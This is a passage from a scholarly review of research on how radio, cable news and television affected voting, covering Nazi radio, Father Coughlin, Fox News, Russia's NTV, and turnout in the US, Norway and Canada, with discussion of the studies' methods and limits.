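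Assuming that four voters listened on each radio subscription, Adena and colleagues estimate persuasion rates of 36.8% for the government's broadcasts in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' in 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers with little education, few of whom owned a radio. The Nazis also needed votes for one particular party, whereas listeners could follow the government's advice by voting for any moderate party or staying at home.

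### What else changed in early 1933

The estimate for March 1933 may also reflect repression, because Hitler's government gained control of the police at the same time as the radio. After the Reichstag, the parliament building, burned in late February, an emergency decree suspended most civil liberties. The police arrested Communist leaders, the government suppressed left-wing newspapers, and Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings. If this repression was heaviest in districts with good radio reception, the Nazi vote could have risen faster there because opponents were afraid.

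Adena and colleagues adjust for population, distance from the nearest large city and the number of industrial workers in each district, which deals with the most obvious form of this problem, but they could not measure how frightened people were. Radio probably won votes for the Nazis in 1933, but some of the 2.9 points may be due to terror.

Votes alone also do not explain how Hitler came to power. The Nazi share of the vote had fallen to 33.1% in November 1932. Hitler became chancellor twelve weeks later through negotiations between Hindenburg and Papen, who were trying to constrain the Nazis. Until then, radio had worked against the Nazis. In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, said that they could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without radio. He was wrong about taking power, since the Nazis gained control of radio only because Hitler was already chancellor.

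Radio may have mattered more to the second half. In March 1933 the Nazis and their coalition partner together won just under 52% of the vote, so 2.9 points was more than their margin over half. But the Enabling Act, which ended parliamentary government, needed a two-thirds majority. Hitler got it with the votes of the Catholic Centre Party, while the Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad.

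Another common explanation for the Nazis' success is Hitler's skill as a speaker. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested this using 455 of Hitler's public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which had a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Because the party chose where Hitler spoke, they first estimated how likely each county was to get a visit, based on the size of its electorate, how close the party was to winning or losing a seat, the distance to an airfield and whether Goebbels had spoken there. They then matched counties within ten kilometres of a speech with counties that had been equally likely to get one but had not, and compared how their votes changed. They left the counties nearest to each speech out of the comparison group because people from those counties might have travelled to hear it.

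The speeches had a negligible effect in every parliamentary election and produced a clear gain only in the presidential runoff of April 1932, after an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign. In a press release from the Hertie School, where Munzert worked, the two researchers conclude that Hitler's charisma mattered less than the economic and political conditions of the time.

Adena and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Many people went to Nazi rallies because they already sympathised, while most people bought a radio for music, sport and plays and heard the politics as well. Selb and Munzert's method would also miss any influence that spread evenly across the country, for instance through newspaper reports of the speeches.

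### Propaganda under the dictatorship

In 1932, the number of people joining the Nazi party had no clear connection with radio reception. Between February and May 1933, more people joined where reception was better, and Adena and colleagues calculate that radio persuaded 58% of the new members. The share whose beliefs changed was probably lower. The estimate again uses a country without radio as the comparison, and by then party membership could help a career, so broadcasts that made it obvious who had won could have brought in members without changing their beliefs.

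Once elections were no longer free, the researchers needed other signs of support. One was the number of Jews deported from each city up to 1942, since most police cases against Jews in these years began with a denunciation by local people. Another was the number of letters that residents sent to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper, between 1935 and 1938. An increase of one standard deviation in signal strength would typically take a city from average reception to better reception than about five cities in six. This increase raised deportations by 21%, from an average of 11.7 people per city, and letters by 22%, from an average of 1.8. It had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in the pogrom of November 1938, which party officials organised.

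These averages combine opposite reactions in different places. The researchers measured how deep antisemitism ran in a city by whether its inhabitants had attacked their Jewish neighbours during the Black Death of 1348–50. In cities with such a pogrom, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a signal one standard deviation stronger was followed by 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

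Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners in the second group of cities knew the propaganda was false and thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews. Broadcasts could have encouraged antisemites simply by signalling that nobody would punish them, but that signal would not explain the drop in letters, so some listeners must have changed their minds, in one direction or the other.

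This evidence is weaker than the evidence on votes because it relies on events six centuries earlier to indicate attitudes in the 1930s, and it compares different cities rather than the same city before and after a change. Two other measures, the far-right vote in 1924 and inequality in landownership, confirm that the propaganda worked best where people were already receptive. The finding that it backfired elsewhere depends mostly on the data on medieval pogroms.

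### Father Coughlin turns against Roosevelt

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting religious talks in 1926 and turned to politics when the Depression began. CBS, a national network, took on his programme in 1930 but dropped it a year later because he would not tone down his attacks on bankers and politicians. He then built his own network by buying time from individual stations. In a 1938 Gallup poll, 27.5% of Americans said they had listened to him regularly before the 1936 election, which suggests a weekly audience of about 30 million.

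Coughlin's slogan changed from "Roosevelt or ruin" in 1933 to "Roosevelt and ruin" by 1936, when he was helping to run William Lemke's third-party campaign for the Union Party. In the 2021 article *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang classified each mention of Roosevelt in the surviving transcripts. In 1933, 66% of the mentions were favourable and none were hostile, while in 1936 almost 80% were hostile and none were favourable. Coughlin had not picked most of his 1936 stations to hurt Roosevelt, since 25 of the 33 had already carried him in 1933.

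The research began as part of a dissertation, *Technology, Media, and Political Change* (Wang, 2020), which uses two methods to estimate Coughlin's effect. The main method compares counties whose radio reception differed because of terrain. Wang used the Irregular Terrain Model to predict the signal each county received, then calculated the signal it would have received if the earth were perfectly smooth, which depends only on the station's power and distance. If two counties have the same smooth-earth signal but one has worse reception, the terrain between it and the station explains the difference. By comparing such counties within the same state, Wang isolated a difference in reception that had little to do with politics. The comparison leaves out the South, where Coughlin had no stations and few Catholics lived.

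A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 percentage points. The Republican, Alf Landon, gained 2.0 of these points, and the smaller parties gained 0.4, too little to distinguish from chance. In the most heavily Catholic quarter of counties, Roosevelt lost 3.4 points and the smaller parties gained 1.4. Coughlin could evidently turn listeners against the president, but had much more difficulty persuading them to support Lemke.

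Wang's other method compares the same counties in 1932 and 1936, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between them. Its simplest version gives a loss for Roosevelt of 1.5 points, and further adjustments make the loss somewhat larger. Coughlin's message changed less between the two elections than the slogans suggest. He privately backed Roosevelt in 1932 but said nothing on the air until after the election, because he believed a priest could not endorse a candidate. The method therefore compares silence with attack, which is closer to the German change in 1929 than to the one in 1933.

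### How well does the American estimate hold up?

The result holds up in most of the obvious checks. Coughlin's signal in 1936 does not predict how counties voted between 1920 and 1932. National network stations that did not carry him had no comparable effect, so radio in general was not the cause. The estimate is still 2.4 points without the counties within 100 miles of a Coughlin station. Comparing neighbouring counties with different reception but almost the same smooth-earth signal gives between 1.5 and 2.1 points. The main exception is that when Wang includes the South, the estimate falls to 1.4 points and is no longer statistically significant.

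Wang calculates a persuasion rate of 28%, meaning that Coughlin changed the votes of 28% of the listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. According to the Gallup poll, one standard deviation of extra signal raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 percentage points. It lowered Roosevelt's share of the vote by 2.4 points, so about one additional listener in five deserted him. Dividing that fraction by 0.707, the share of the vote that Roosevelt would supposedly have won without Coughlin, gives 28%. *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), the American Economic Association's interview with Wang, overstates this by describing it as more than a quarter of all listeners.

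Given the margin of error, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11% and 46%. The figure of 70.7% is also doubtful, because Roosevelt actually won 58.4% in these counties, which would mean that Coughlin lost him twelve points. Only about 30% of the people in the poll's non-southern sample had listened regularly. If Coughlin had changed the votes of 28% of the Roosevelt supporters among them, Roosevelt would have lost about six points. Putting a six-point loss in the formula gives a persuasion rate of 31%, so the error makes little difference to the rate. A more serious problem is that the poll asked people to remember what they had listened to about a year and a half earlier, and recorded only which state they lived in.

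Whatever the exact rate, Coughlin did not threaten Roosevelt's victory in 1936. Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states, and Wang calculates that he would have lost only one more, New Hampshire, if exposure had been one standard deviation higher in every state.

### After Coughlin left the air

Coughlin lost access to the airwaves in 1940, after broadcasters adopted a code against selling time for controversial talks, but the difference between counties remained. A signal one standard deviation stronger in 1936 was associated with a loss of 3.0 points for Roosevelt in 1940 and 3.4 points in 1944. The effect on the Democratic vote shrank after Roosevelt's death in 1945 and had disappeared by 1972.

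Oddly, the effect was larger four years after the broadcasts ended than during them. In the American Economic Association interview, Wang points to surveys in which many people still held views like Coughlin's, associating the Democrats with communism and with taking the country into war. But the counties with good reception may also have differed in some way that affected their politics only once war was approaching, such as how strongly they opposed American involvement. Such a difference could not be seen in their earlier votes.

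By 1938 Coughlin was openly antisemitic and described Nazi Germany's attacks on Jews as a defence against communism. Wang therefore tested whether his broadcasts affected sympathy with fascism, using FBI records of 54 cities with a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, in 1940. One standard deviation of extra signal in 1939 made a city about nine percentage points more likely to have a branch. Fewer than 6% of the cities in the comparison had one, so the effect is remarkably large, and its direction is more credible than its size. Wang found no clear effect on branches of the Bund's predecessor in 1934, before Coughlin's antisemitic turn, but fewer than 2% of the cities had one, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

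Coughlin also campaigned against American involvement in the Second World War. In 1944, people bought about 17% less in war bonds per head in counties where his signal was one standard deviation stronger. The evidence on attitudes to Jews is weaker. In surveys between 1964 and 1992, people living where the signal had been stronger rated their feelings towards Jews about one point colder on a 100-point scale. This difference is no longer statistically significant when Wang compares people within the same state, and the surveys did not record where anyone had lived in the 1930s.

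### Radio owners and relief money

People also learned from radio what their government was doing, which gave politicians a reason to treat listeners well. In *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, Strömberg (2004) finds that American counties with many radio listeners received more money from a major New Deal relief programme, after adjusting for poverty, unemployment and other differences.

An earlier version, Strömberg (1999), *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, gives the reasoning behind this. State governors distributed the relief money among counties. In Strömberg's model, the votes a politician gains by promising a county another dollar per person depend on four things multiplied together: the share of residents who hear of the promise, the share who vote, the share who are close to undecided, and how much residents value the dollar. A politician who wants to win will move money between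 counties until the last dollar gains the same number of votes everywhere. If radio lets more people in one county hear the promise, that county gets more money.

The programme ran from 1933 to 1935 and at its peak supported about 16% of Americans. The share of households with a radio then ranged from 5% in Mississippi to 63% in New Jersey. In the 1999 version, each additional percentage point of households with a radio raised a county's relief money by 0.62%. Of this, 0.55% came directly from better-informed voters and 0.07% came through turnout, which rose by 0.11 percentage points for each point of radio ownership. A county one standard deviation higher in radio ownership received 11% more relief money.

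This evidence lacks the main strength of the German and Coughlin studies, because households chose whether to buy a radio. Strömberg can rule out that relief money simply went to richer counties, since wealthier counties received less of it when other things were equal. But counties with many radios may also have been better organised or better connected to the governor. The effect on turnout is also hard to find elsewhere. Adena and colleagues found only small and inconsistent effects in Germany, and Wang found almost none from Coughlin. But they studied exposure to political campaigns on the radio, while Strömberg studied radio ownership.

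If Strömberg is right, radio strengthened one part of democracy by helping voters reward politicians who served them. But each state had a limited amount of relief to distribute, so the extra money for listeners came from people without a radio. Counties with more illiterate people also received less. A new medium can improve accountability for the people who have it while leaving others worse off.

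### One channel or many

The persuasion rates give little warning of which country's democracy would fail:

| Broadcasts | What they urged | Persuasion rate | Who else could speak on the radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German government, 1930 | not voting for extremist parties | 36.8% | other parties, but not Nazis or Communists |
| Nazis, February–March 1933 | voting Nazi | 9.8% | only their coalition partner |
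| Coughlin, 1936 | voting against Roosevelt | 28.1% | Roosevelt and the other parties |

By this measure, Coughlin's broadcasts were nearly three times as persuasive as the Nazis' first radio campaign. Some of the gap arises because Coughlin urged people to vote against someone, while the Nazis urged them to vote for a particular party. But the Nazis clearly did not need unusually persuasive broadcasts, because they controlled the police and a state radio channel on which their opponents could not reply.

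Coughlin had neither. He had to buy time from stations that could refuse to sell it, and his listeners could hear the other side by turning the dial. Roosevelt gave regular radio addresses, and the two main parties had spent nearly $5 million on radio in the 1932 campaign. The branches of the Bund suggest that Coughlin did harm despite this competition, but the competition meant that winning over some voters did not let him silence anyone else.

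Germany and the United States also differed in many other ways, including the age of their democracies, so comparing them cannot prove that control of the radio decided the outcome. The change within Germany is better evidence about control, because the country and most of the transmitters were the same before and after. Adena and colleagues conclude from it that keeping extremists off the air can help to protect a young democracy, and in 1930 it probably did. But the protection lasted only as long as the government that provided it, and the central control that had kept Hitler off the radio then allowed him to exclude his opponents within days. The same danger exists with any medium whose owner can change its message everywhere at once, and chatbots may be such a medium. In Weimar Germany, a rule about who could speak was no substitute for several broadcasters that no single government could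 take over.

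## Partisan television and the slow movement of votes

American party newspapers won few votes because most of their readers already agreed with them. Television viewers also choose what to watch, but the conservative cable channel Fox News has gained votes for Republicans in one election after another. Rupert Murdoch launched it in October 1996, nine years after federal regulators dropped the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to air opposing views.

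Fox's early audience was more mixed than a party newspaper's. In a survey from 2000 and early 2001, 38% of people who had watched it in the past week were Republicans, 29% were Democrats and the rest were independents. People also come across a channel while looking for something else. Because the channel is on every day for years, an influence too small to notice in any one year can add up until some viewers change the party they identify with.

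### Neighbouring towns with and without Fox News

Cable systems could carry a limited number of channels, and nine in ten towns had only one cable company, so a town's access to Fox depended largely on when that company signed with Fox. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, carried Fox in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5%. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) treated these differences as a natural experiment. They collected election results from 9,256 towns in 28 states and compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without Fox. By 2000, Fox had reached 20% of the towns, with 34% of the population.

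After adjusting for the make-up of the population and the size of the cable system, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that towns with Fox moved towards the Republicans by 0.4 percentage points more than other towns in the same congressional district, and by 0.7 points more than other towns in the same county. Without these adjustments, the towns with Fox moved towards the Republicans very slightly less than the others, but they were also more than twice as large on average.

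Because an effect that appears only after adjustment is suspect, DellaVigna and Kaplan applied the same adjustments to elections held before Fox News existed. They found that votes in the towns that later got the channel had not been shifting differently from votes elsewhere. An earlier draft of their study had found no effect, mainly because it weighted villages and cities equally and included several hundred towns with unreliable data.

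*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the places the original data classified as lacking Fox actually had it. With better data, the estimated Republican gain is 0.26 to 0.36 points. The drop is surprising because random errors of this kind usually hide part of an effect, so correcting them should have raised the estimate. The effect is probably real, but the original figures were too high.

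Even a small effect mattered in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated that Fox moved about 10,800 votes in the state. The same calculation with the corrected estimates still gives at least 5,000.

The persuasion rate is much less certain than the change in votes. If the audience is everyone who remembered watching Fox in the past week, the original estimates imply that the channel persuaded 3% to 8% of viewers who were not already voting Republican. If the audience is only people whose diaries recorded at least one full half-hour of Fox, the rate is 12% to 28%. Martin and Yurukoglu's model, which counts viewers who started out as Democrats, gives 58% for the same election.

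Fox also raised the Republican vote in Senate races by 0.7 points, although it barely covered most of them. In the two months before the election, two of its main talk shows mentioned New York's candidates, Hillary Clinton and Rick Lazio, 99 times and all other Senate candidates combined 73 times. Yet the effect was no larger in New York than elsewhere, so Fox seems to have changed how viewers felt about the parties rather than what they thought of particular candidates.

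### What a channel's number reveals

Within a few years almost every cable subscriber could get Fox, so researchers could no longer compare places with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used its channel number, because Fox drew more viewers where its number was low and close to the most popular channels.

Channel numbers were set largely by chance in the mid-1990s, when cable companies were upgrading their equipment and adding many new channels, often in the order they signed them. Companies then rarely changed the numbers because they feared confusing customers. Martin and Yurukoglu found that Fox did not have lower numbers in places that had voted Republican in 1996. They also found that Fox's number on the local cable system did not predict how much satellite viewers in the same neighbourhoods, who all had a single national line-up, watched it. Cable companies had therefore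 probably not given Fox better positions where it was already popular.

Lowering Fox's channel number by one standard deviation, or roughly 15 places, raised viewing of Fox by 2.5 minutes a week and the Republican vote in 2008 by 0.3 percentage points. The 2.5 minutes is an average over all households, so it probably reflects a few people watching much longer. The estimate is similar when comparing only places within the same county, but the margin of error then includes zero.

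To work out how such influence builds up, Martin and Yurukoglu modelled each viewer's politics as a position on a left–right scale. In simplified form, a year of watching one channel changes it as follows:

new position = (old position + ρ × hours × channel's position)/(1 + ρ × hours)

Hours means hours watched per week, and ρ is the strength of the channel's influence, which they estimate at 0.052. Someone who watches an hour a week therefore moves about 5% of the way towards the channel's position in a year. If they keep watching at that rate and nothing else influences them, they move about 40% of the way in ten years.

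People in the model also prefer channels close to their own views. As their views move towards a channel's, they watch it more, which moves them further. Over ten simulated years, this loop split a population with one central peak of opinion into separate groups on the left and right. The split did not appear when Martin and Yurukoglu removed the preference for like-minded news. With the preference included, polarisation rose by only 2.5% on their measure, which is close to their estimate of the actual rise among the American public and far less than the rise in the House of Representatives.

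In the model, the Republican share of the presidential vote without Fox would have been 0.46 percentage points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. Over those years, Fox's audience roughly doubled and its language moved to the right. The 2008 figure is uncertain because people watched Fox for about an hour a week on average, while the evidence comes from differences of a few minutes caused by the channel's number. If the minutes in that hour had less effect on average than those few extra minutes, the true effect was smaller.

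### From president to governor

Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*, applied the same method to four offices between 1998 and 2020. They found little effect on presidential elections in 2000 and 2004, which sits awkwardly with the model's 3.59 points. The effect then grew until 2016 and levelled off. These are their estimates of what a channel number one standard deviation lower added to the Republican vote share:

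| Office | Gain in percentage points | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.5 | 2012 |
| President | 0.6 | 2016 and 2020 |
| House of Representatives | 0.6 to 1.6 | since about 2012 |
| Senate | 0.5 to 0.75 | since 2014 |
| Governor | 0.6 | 2015–2018 |

The estimates for the House are noisy and became statistically significant only in 2018. Still, the similarity across offices suggests that Fox changed party loyalty, because a national channel gives little coverage to most candidates for governor. Surveys of about 661,000 Americans support this. From 2006 onwards, the same difference in channel number raised the share of people calling themselves Republicans by about 0.75 percentage points. The evidence that their opinions on policy also moved to the right is weaker.

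The published version, *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024), reports the effect per unit of viewing. An increase of 0.05 rating points raised the Republican vote by at least half a percentage point in recent elections for all four offices. A rating point means that 1% of people are watching at an average moment, so 0.05 points is about five minutes a week per person. The effect is therefore roughly a tenth of a percentage point for each weekly minute, close to Martin and Yurukoglu's estimate for 2008. But channel numbers hardly change, so people in places where the channel has a low number have watched more of it for many years. The half-point effect is the result of all those years of viewing, and five more minutes a week in only the month before an election would probably have a much smaller effect.

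### Fox News and the Tea Party

These studies don't show which voters moved. People usually assume they were swing voters, because committed Republicans would vote Republican anyway. Li and Martin (2025), in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, looked instead at a contest among Republicans. The Tea Party was a right-wing movement that began in 2009 with protests against President Obama and against Republican leaders it considered too moderate. In 2010 its candidates challenged other Republicans in primaries, the elections in which American parties choose their nominees.

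Fox publicised the Tea Party's first national rallies weeks in advance, but rallies were not noticeably larger in counties where Fox had a lower channel number. Once the movement had candidates, Fox gave them more airtime than its rivals did, especially during the primaries, and devoted more coverage to immigration enforcement, one of their favourite subjects. A channel number one standard deviation lower did raise donations to Tea Party candidates, by about 11%, but had no clear effect on donations to other Republicans.

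Li and Martin also obtained local primary results for 74 Tea Party candidates in 16 states. Within the same congressional district, where everyone had the same choice of candidates, a Fox channel number one standard deviation lower raised the Tea Party candidate's share by two percentage points, more than the effect on most general elections. Turnout in the primaries did not measurably change, so Fox seems to have won over people who were already voting in them. Much of the extra money also came from people who had given to politicians before, apparently including many moderate Republicans.

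Party loyalty normally protects voters from persuasion, since a Republican who knows only the candidates' parties can still choose the Republican. It doesn't help in a primary, because all the candidates belong to the same party and many are unknown. A channel that Republicans already trust can therefore have more influence over whom they nominate than over which party they support.

Studies of general elections can miss changes in the kind of candidate a party elects. If a Tea Party candidate defeats a moderate in the primary of a safe Republican district and then wins in November, the Republican share of the vote may hardly change, but the district has a very different representative. Most of the 47 Tea Party Republicans who entered the House after the 2010 election were more conservative than the most right-wing Republicans before them. They later helped force a government shutdown over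 the objections of their own leaders. A forecast about chatbots based only on which party wins would miss such changes too.

The Tea Party study covers a single, unusual election cycle. Li and Martin contrast the Tea Party with Occupy Wall Street, a left-wing protest movement of the same period that no cable channel adopted. Their transcripts contain coverage of Occupy's protests but no airtime for its leaders. The two movements differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

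### The only independent channel in Russia

NTV, the independent television station, reached about three-quarters of Russia's population at the time of the 1999 parliamentary election. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) found that NTV lowered the vote for the government party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so it may have put some people off the government party without persuading them to vote for anyone else.

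These effects are many times larger than the effect of Fox in 2000. NTV contradicted what viewers heard on every other national channel, and the government party had been founded only that autumn, so few people had long-standing loyalty to it. An earlier version of the paper (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) reports that NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and more effect on retired people, who watched more television.

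DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox's effect was also smaller where cable systems carried more channels, by 0.13 to 0.19 points for every ten additional channels. Fewer people may simply have watched Fox when they had more to choose from, but the wider choice still reduced its influence.

### Why single advertisements do so little

Experiments with political advertisements seem to contradict these findings. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 randomised experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, testing 49 advertisements on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and had no clear effect on how people intended to vote. The effects were similarly small for attacks and positive messages, for Democrats and Republicans, and early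 and late in the campaign, so the small average did not come from large effects on different people cancelling out.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned areas to receive online advertisements, which were shown more than 1.1 million times, and found an equally small effect on actual votes. They note that such effects also faded quickly in most earlier studies.

Both sets of findings can be true because they measure the effects of very different amounts of exposure. Five extra minutes of Fox a week adds up to more than four hours a year, the length of about 500 thirty-second advertisements. That much viewing, year after year, moved the vote by about half a point. If each broadcast has a tiny effect that soon fades, a daily channel can renew it before it disappears. An advertisement also usually promotes one candidate, so its effect no longer matters after the election, whereas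 a viewer who becomes a Republican may vote for the party's candidates for decades.

Rival campaigns also answer each other's advertisements, so one side's gains partly cancel the other's. But in Yale's summary of the research, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock says that effects of this size could still decide a close election.

The experiments give a reason to distrust the largest estimates for Fox. If half a minute of professional persuasion barely changes anyone's mind, a persuasion rate of 58% needs stronger evidence than a model can provide. The estimates of a few tenths of a point are much easier to believe, and they rest more directly on the data.

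### Damage or ordinary competition?

Fox can be defended as ordinary competition because it gave conservative viewers something the existing networks did not, and anyone who disliked it could watch a rival. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox raised turnout, particularly in Democratic districts, although Martin and Yurukoglu could not establish a clear effect on turnout.

Ash and Galletta (2023), in *How Cable News Reshaped Local Government*, found that exposure to Fox also reduced local governments' revenues and spending, partly by changing what voters wanted. Politicians who respond to voters' wishes are doing their job, even if a television channel helped form those wishes. In Congress, Fox's effects on legislators' behaviour and on public policy were more limited than popular accounts suggest, at least at first, according to *A New Sheriff in Town*.

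The first reason to call Fox's effect on votes damage is that it has lasted. The effect had not shrunk by 2004 and later grew, even though Fox's slant was well known by 2000 and viewers who know a channel is slanted should learn to discount what it broadcasts. A larger audience may explain some of this, but we would also expect the same pattern if viewers never fully allowed for the slant.

Commercial pressure also seems to have restrained Fox less than it restrained newspapers. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox would have attracted more viewers with more centrist programming, and that its slant was close to the one that would win the most Republican votes. Its owners did not necessarily give up profit for politics, because a distinctive channel may earn more from cable companies, but the search for viewers did not move the channel to the centre. MSNBC, its liberal rival, did not offset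 Fox's influence, because it had a smaller audience and no clear effect on votes.

On the evidence so far, the shift in American votes looks more like democratic competition than damage to democracy. Democrats won the presidency in 2008, 2012 and 2020, when Fox's effect was at or near its largest, so they could still compete. That judgement would change if Fox left its viewers knowing less about politics or less willing to accept a lost election, but these studies measured neither. It would also change if rival channels disappeared. Fox had 57% of the cable news audience in November 2025, according to Fox News (2025), but the other channels were still on the air. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, a single owner of all three main cable news channels could have moved the 2008 vote by up to 29 points by switching them from one party's side to the other's, compared with 16 points for Fox alone.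 Those figures extrapolate far beyond the model's data, but ownership mattered in Russia, where a state-controlled company took over NTV in 2001 and Russians lost the one national channel that had helped the opposition compete.

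## Television as entertainment: lost information and lower turnout

Fox News and NTV changed elections by persuading viewers. Television can also change an election without persuading anybody, because people enjoy it more than their old evening activities and spend less time with newspapers and radio. If the programmes they watch instead carry less political news, they know less about who is standing for office, especially in local contests that broadcasters hardly cover, and some don't vote as a result. Displacement is the loss of political information that occurs when a new medium draws time away from older, more informative ones.

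A new medium can displace political information even if it carries some good political programmes. Television made entertainment much easier to get but political information only a little easier, so many people consumed more entertainment and less information.

### American turnout after television

The federal government licensed commercial television in July 1941, but within a year it banned the building of new stations to save materials for the war. After the war the regulator issued more than a hundred licences, then stopped from September 1948 until April 1952 because stations were interfering with each other's signals. Some places therefore had television years before others. In many markets, the share of households with a television rose from almost nothing to 70% in about five years.

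*Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) used these delays to estimate television's effect on voting. The largest and richest cities got stations first, but their signals reached about a hundred miles, so Gentzkow could compare similar counties inside and outside that range. Chicago's television market, for example, included Newton County, Indiana, which had no urban population and 27 people per square mile.

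Each decade of television lowered turnout by about two percentage points in off-year elections, the congressional, state and local elections held midway between presidential ones. The estimated drop for presidential years was 0.7 points a decade, too small to distinguish from zero. Gentzkow also split the counties into thirds by each of six characteristics, including population and income, and repeated the analysis within each third. All eighteen estimates were negative, and seventeen were statistically significant. The effect was at least as large in sparsely populated counties as in dense ones, so some other change in the big cities probably didn't cause the drop in turnout.

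Outside the South, average off-year turnout was 11 points lower in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1950s. In Gentzkow's preferred model, television accounts for 5.6 of those points, or about half the decline, and for 3.1 of the 13 points lost in presidential years, or about a quarter. In other versions of the model, it accounts for 4.1 to 9.5 points of the off-year decline.

How long the effect lasted is even less certain. Television's effect on turnout would take either six or 93 years to disappear, depending on how the model allows for differences between counties. Gentzkow can't tell whether the effect faded or was always weaker in the counties that got television late. The evidence that television lowered off-year turnout is strong, but the claim that it explains half of the long decline is a rough estimate.

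### What viewers stopped learning

Early television carried little news. Until 1963, the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes. Local stations usually scheduled half an hour, including twenty minutes of sport and weather. In 1950 and 1955, network radio carried about seven times as much regular news as network television, but between those years the average household's radio listening fell from four hours a day to just over two.

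Between 1946 and 1952, newspaper circulation per person also fell in states that already had television, relative to states that didn't have it yet. The gap mostly stopped widening after 1953, when the late states had television as well. The figures begin only in 1945, so they can't show whether newspapers in the early states were already losing readers before television arrived.

A national survey of 1,899 people around the 1952 election, just after the licensing freeze, provides more direct evidence. Gentzkow compared respondents in counties with and without television, adjusting for income, education and other differences. Those with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio.

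Television also reduced what voters knew about the candidates. After the election, 49% of people who had voted for the House of Representatives could name the candidate they had chosen. Having television lowered the chance that they could by 34 percentage points. The drop was 24 points for the Senate and 11 points for governor, though the governor result could be due to chance. Displacement would produce this ordering, because House races are the most local of the three and television stations had the least time for them. The sizes of the effects are less reliable. The true House effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 55 points, and a single survey can't show what people in the same counties knew before television came.

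If television lowers turnout by reducing what people know about local politics, it should lower turnout more where one station serves many congressional districts and can cover each only briefly. Gentzkow found this pattern in off-year elections but not in presidential ones. However, the 1952 survey did not show that people in these markets knew less about their candidates, so that step in the argument lacks support.

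A newspaper strike in 1992 left Pittsburgh residents with television but no local paper for eight months. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak found that they knew less about their House race than similar people in a nearby county, but just as much about the presidential race. This fits the American newspaper records, in which a new daily paper still raised turnout in congressional elections after television arrived.

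### Public and commercial television in Norway

When Norway's parliament debated whether to introduce television, opponents warned of "American conditions". The country chose a public service broadcaster, one that is publicly funded, has a legal duty to inform and is meant to be independent of the government. The service, modelled on the BBC, began in 1960 but took more than two decades to reach everyone because of Norway's mountains. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (Sørensen, 2019) used this slow spread to compare places that got a signal at different times.

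In Norway, turnout rose modestly where television arrived. Interviews with the same people at three successive national elections show that television also made them more interested in politics. According to BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017), television replaced radio as a source of political information but did not reduce newspaper subscriptions. Local newspapers were the main source of news about local politics, so Norwegians kept the local political news that many Americans had lost. Turnout rose by a similar amount in local council elections, although television gave them little coverage, perhaps because interest in national politics spilled over.

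Norway liberalised broadcasting in 1981, and cable networks carrying commercial channels spread from place to place. *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that where more households had cable, people came across less political information in the media and turnout in municipal elections fell. The drop was largest among people with fewer years of schooling, who watched the most cable television. Municipalities then spent less overall and gave a larger share of their budgets to education. Ellingsen and Hernæs think this happened because less educated residents had become less informed and less likely to vote than everyone else. If so, replacing political information with entertainment also changes whose wishes politicians have reason to follow.

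The two Norwegian results suggest that programming duties matter, because a broadcaster that must carry serious news in the middle of the evening can inform people who switched on for a film. But a lack of choice could also explain the results. Before cable, most Norwegians had only the public channel, so anyone who wanted to watch television at news time had to watch the news. Cable gave them an alternative, and turnout might have fallen even if every new channel had been required to carry a news bulletin.

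The comparison is also uneven because the public channel arrived in homes without television, while cable added channels to homes that already had it. The two changes came about twenty years apart, and voters' habits and choice of newspapers had changed in between. The Norwegian studies show that television's effect on turnout varies, but because of these other differences, they can't show how much of the variation came from the duty to inform.

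### Why public ownership was not enough in Canada

Canada provides a closer comparison, because public and private television arrived there at the same time. From the opening of the first stations in September 1952 until 1958, the government allowed only one station in each area, so some Canadians got the public broadcaster, the CBC, and others got a private station. Private stations had to carry some of the CBC's national programmes, but they also made local news, which was popular and cheap to make. For every hour of national news and information in prime time, private stations broadcast about 40 minutes of local material, compared with 18 minutes on public stations.

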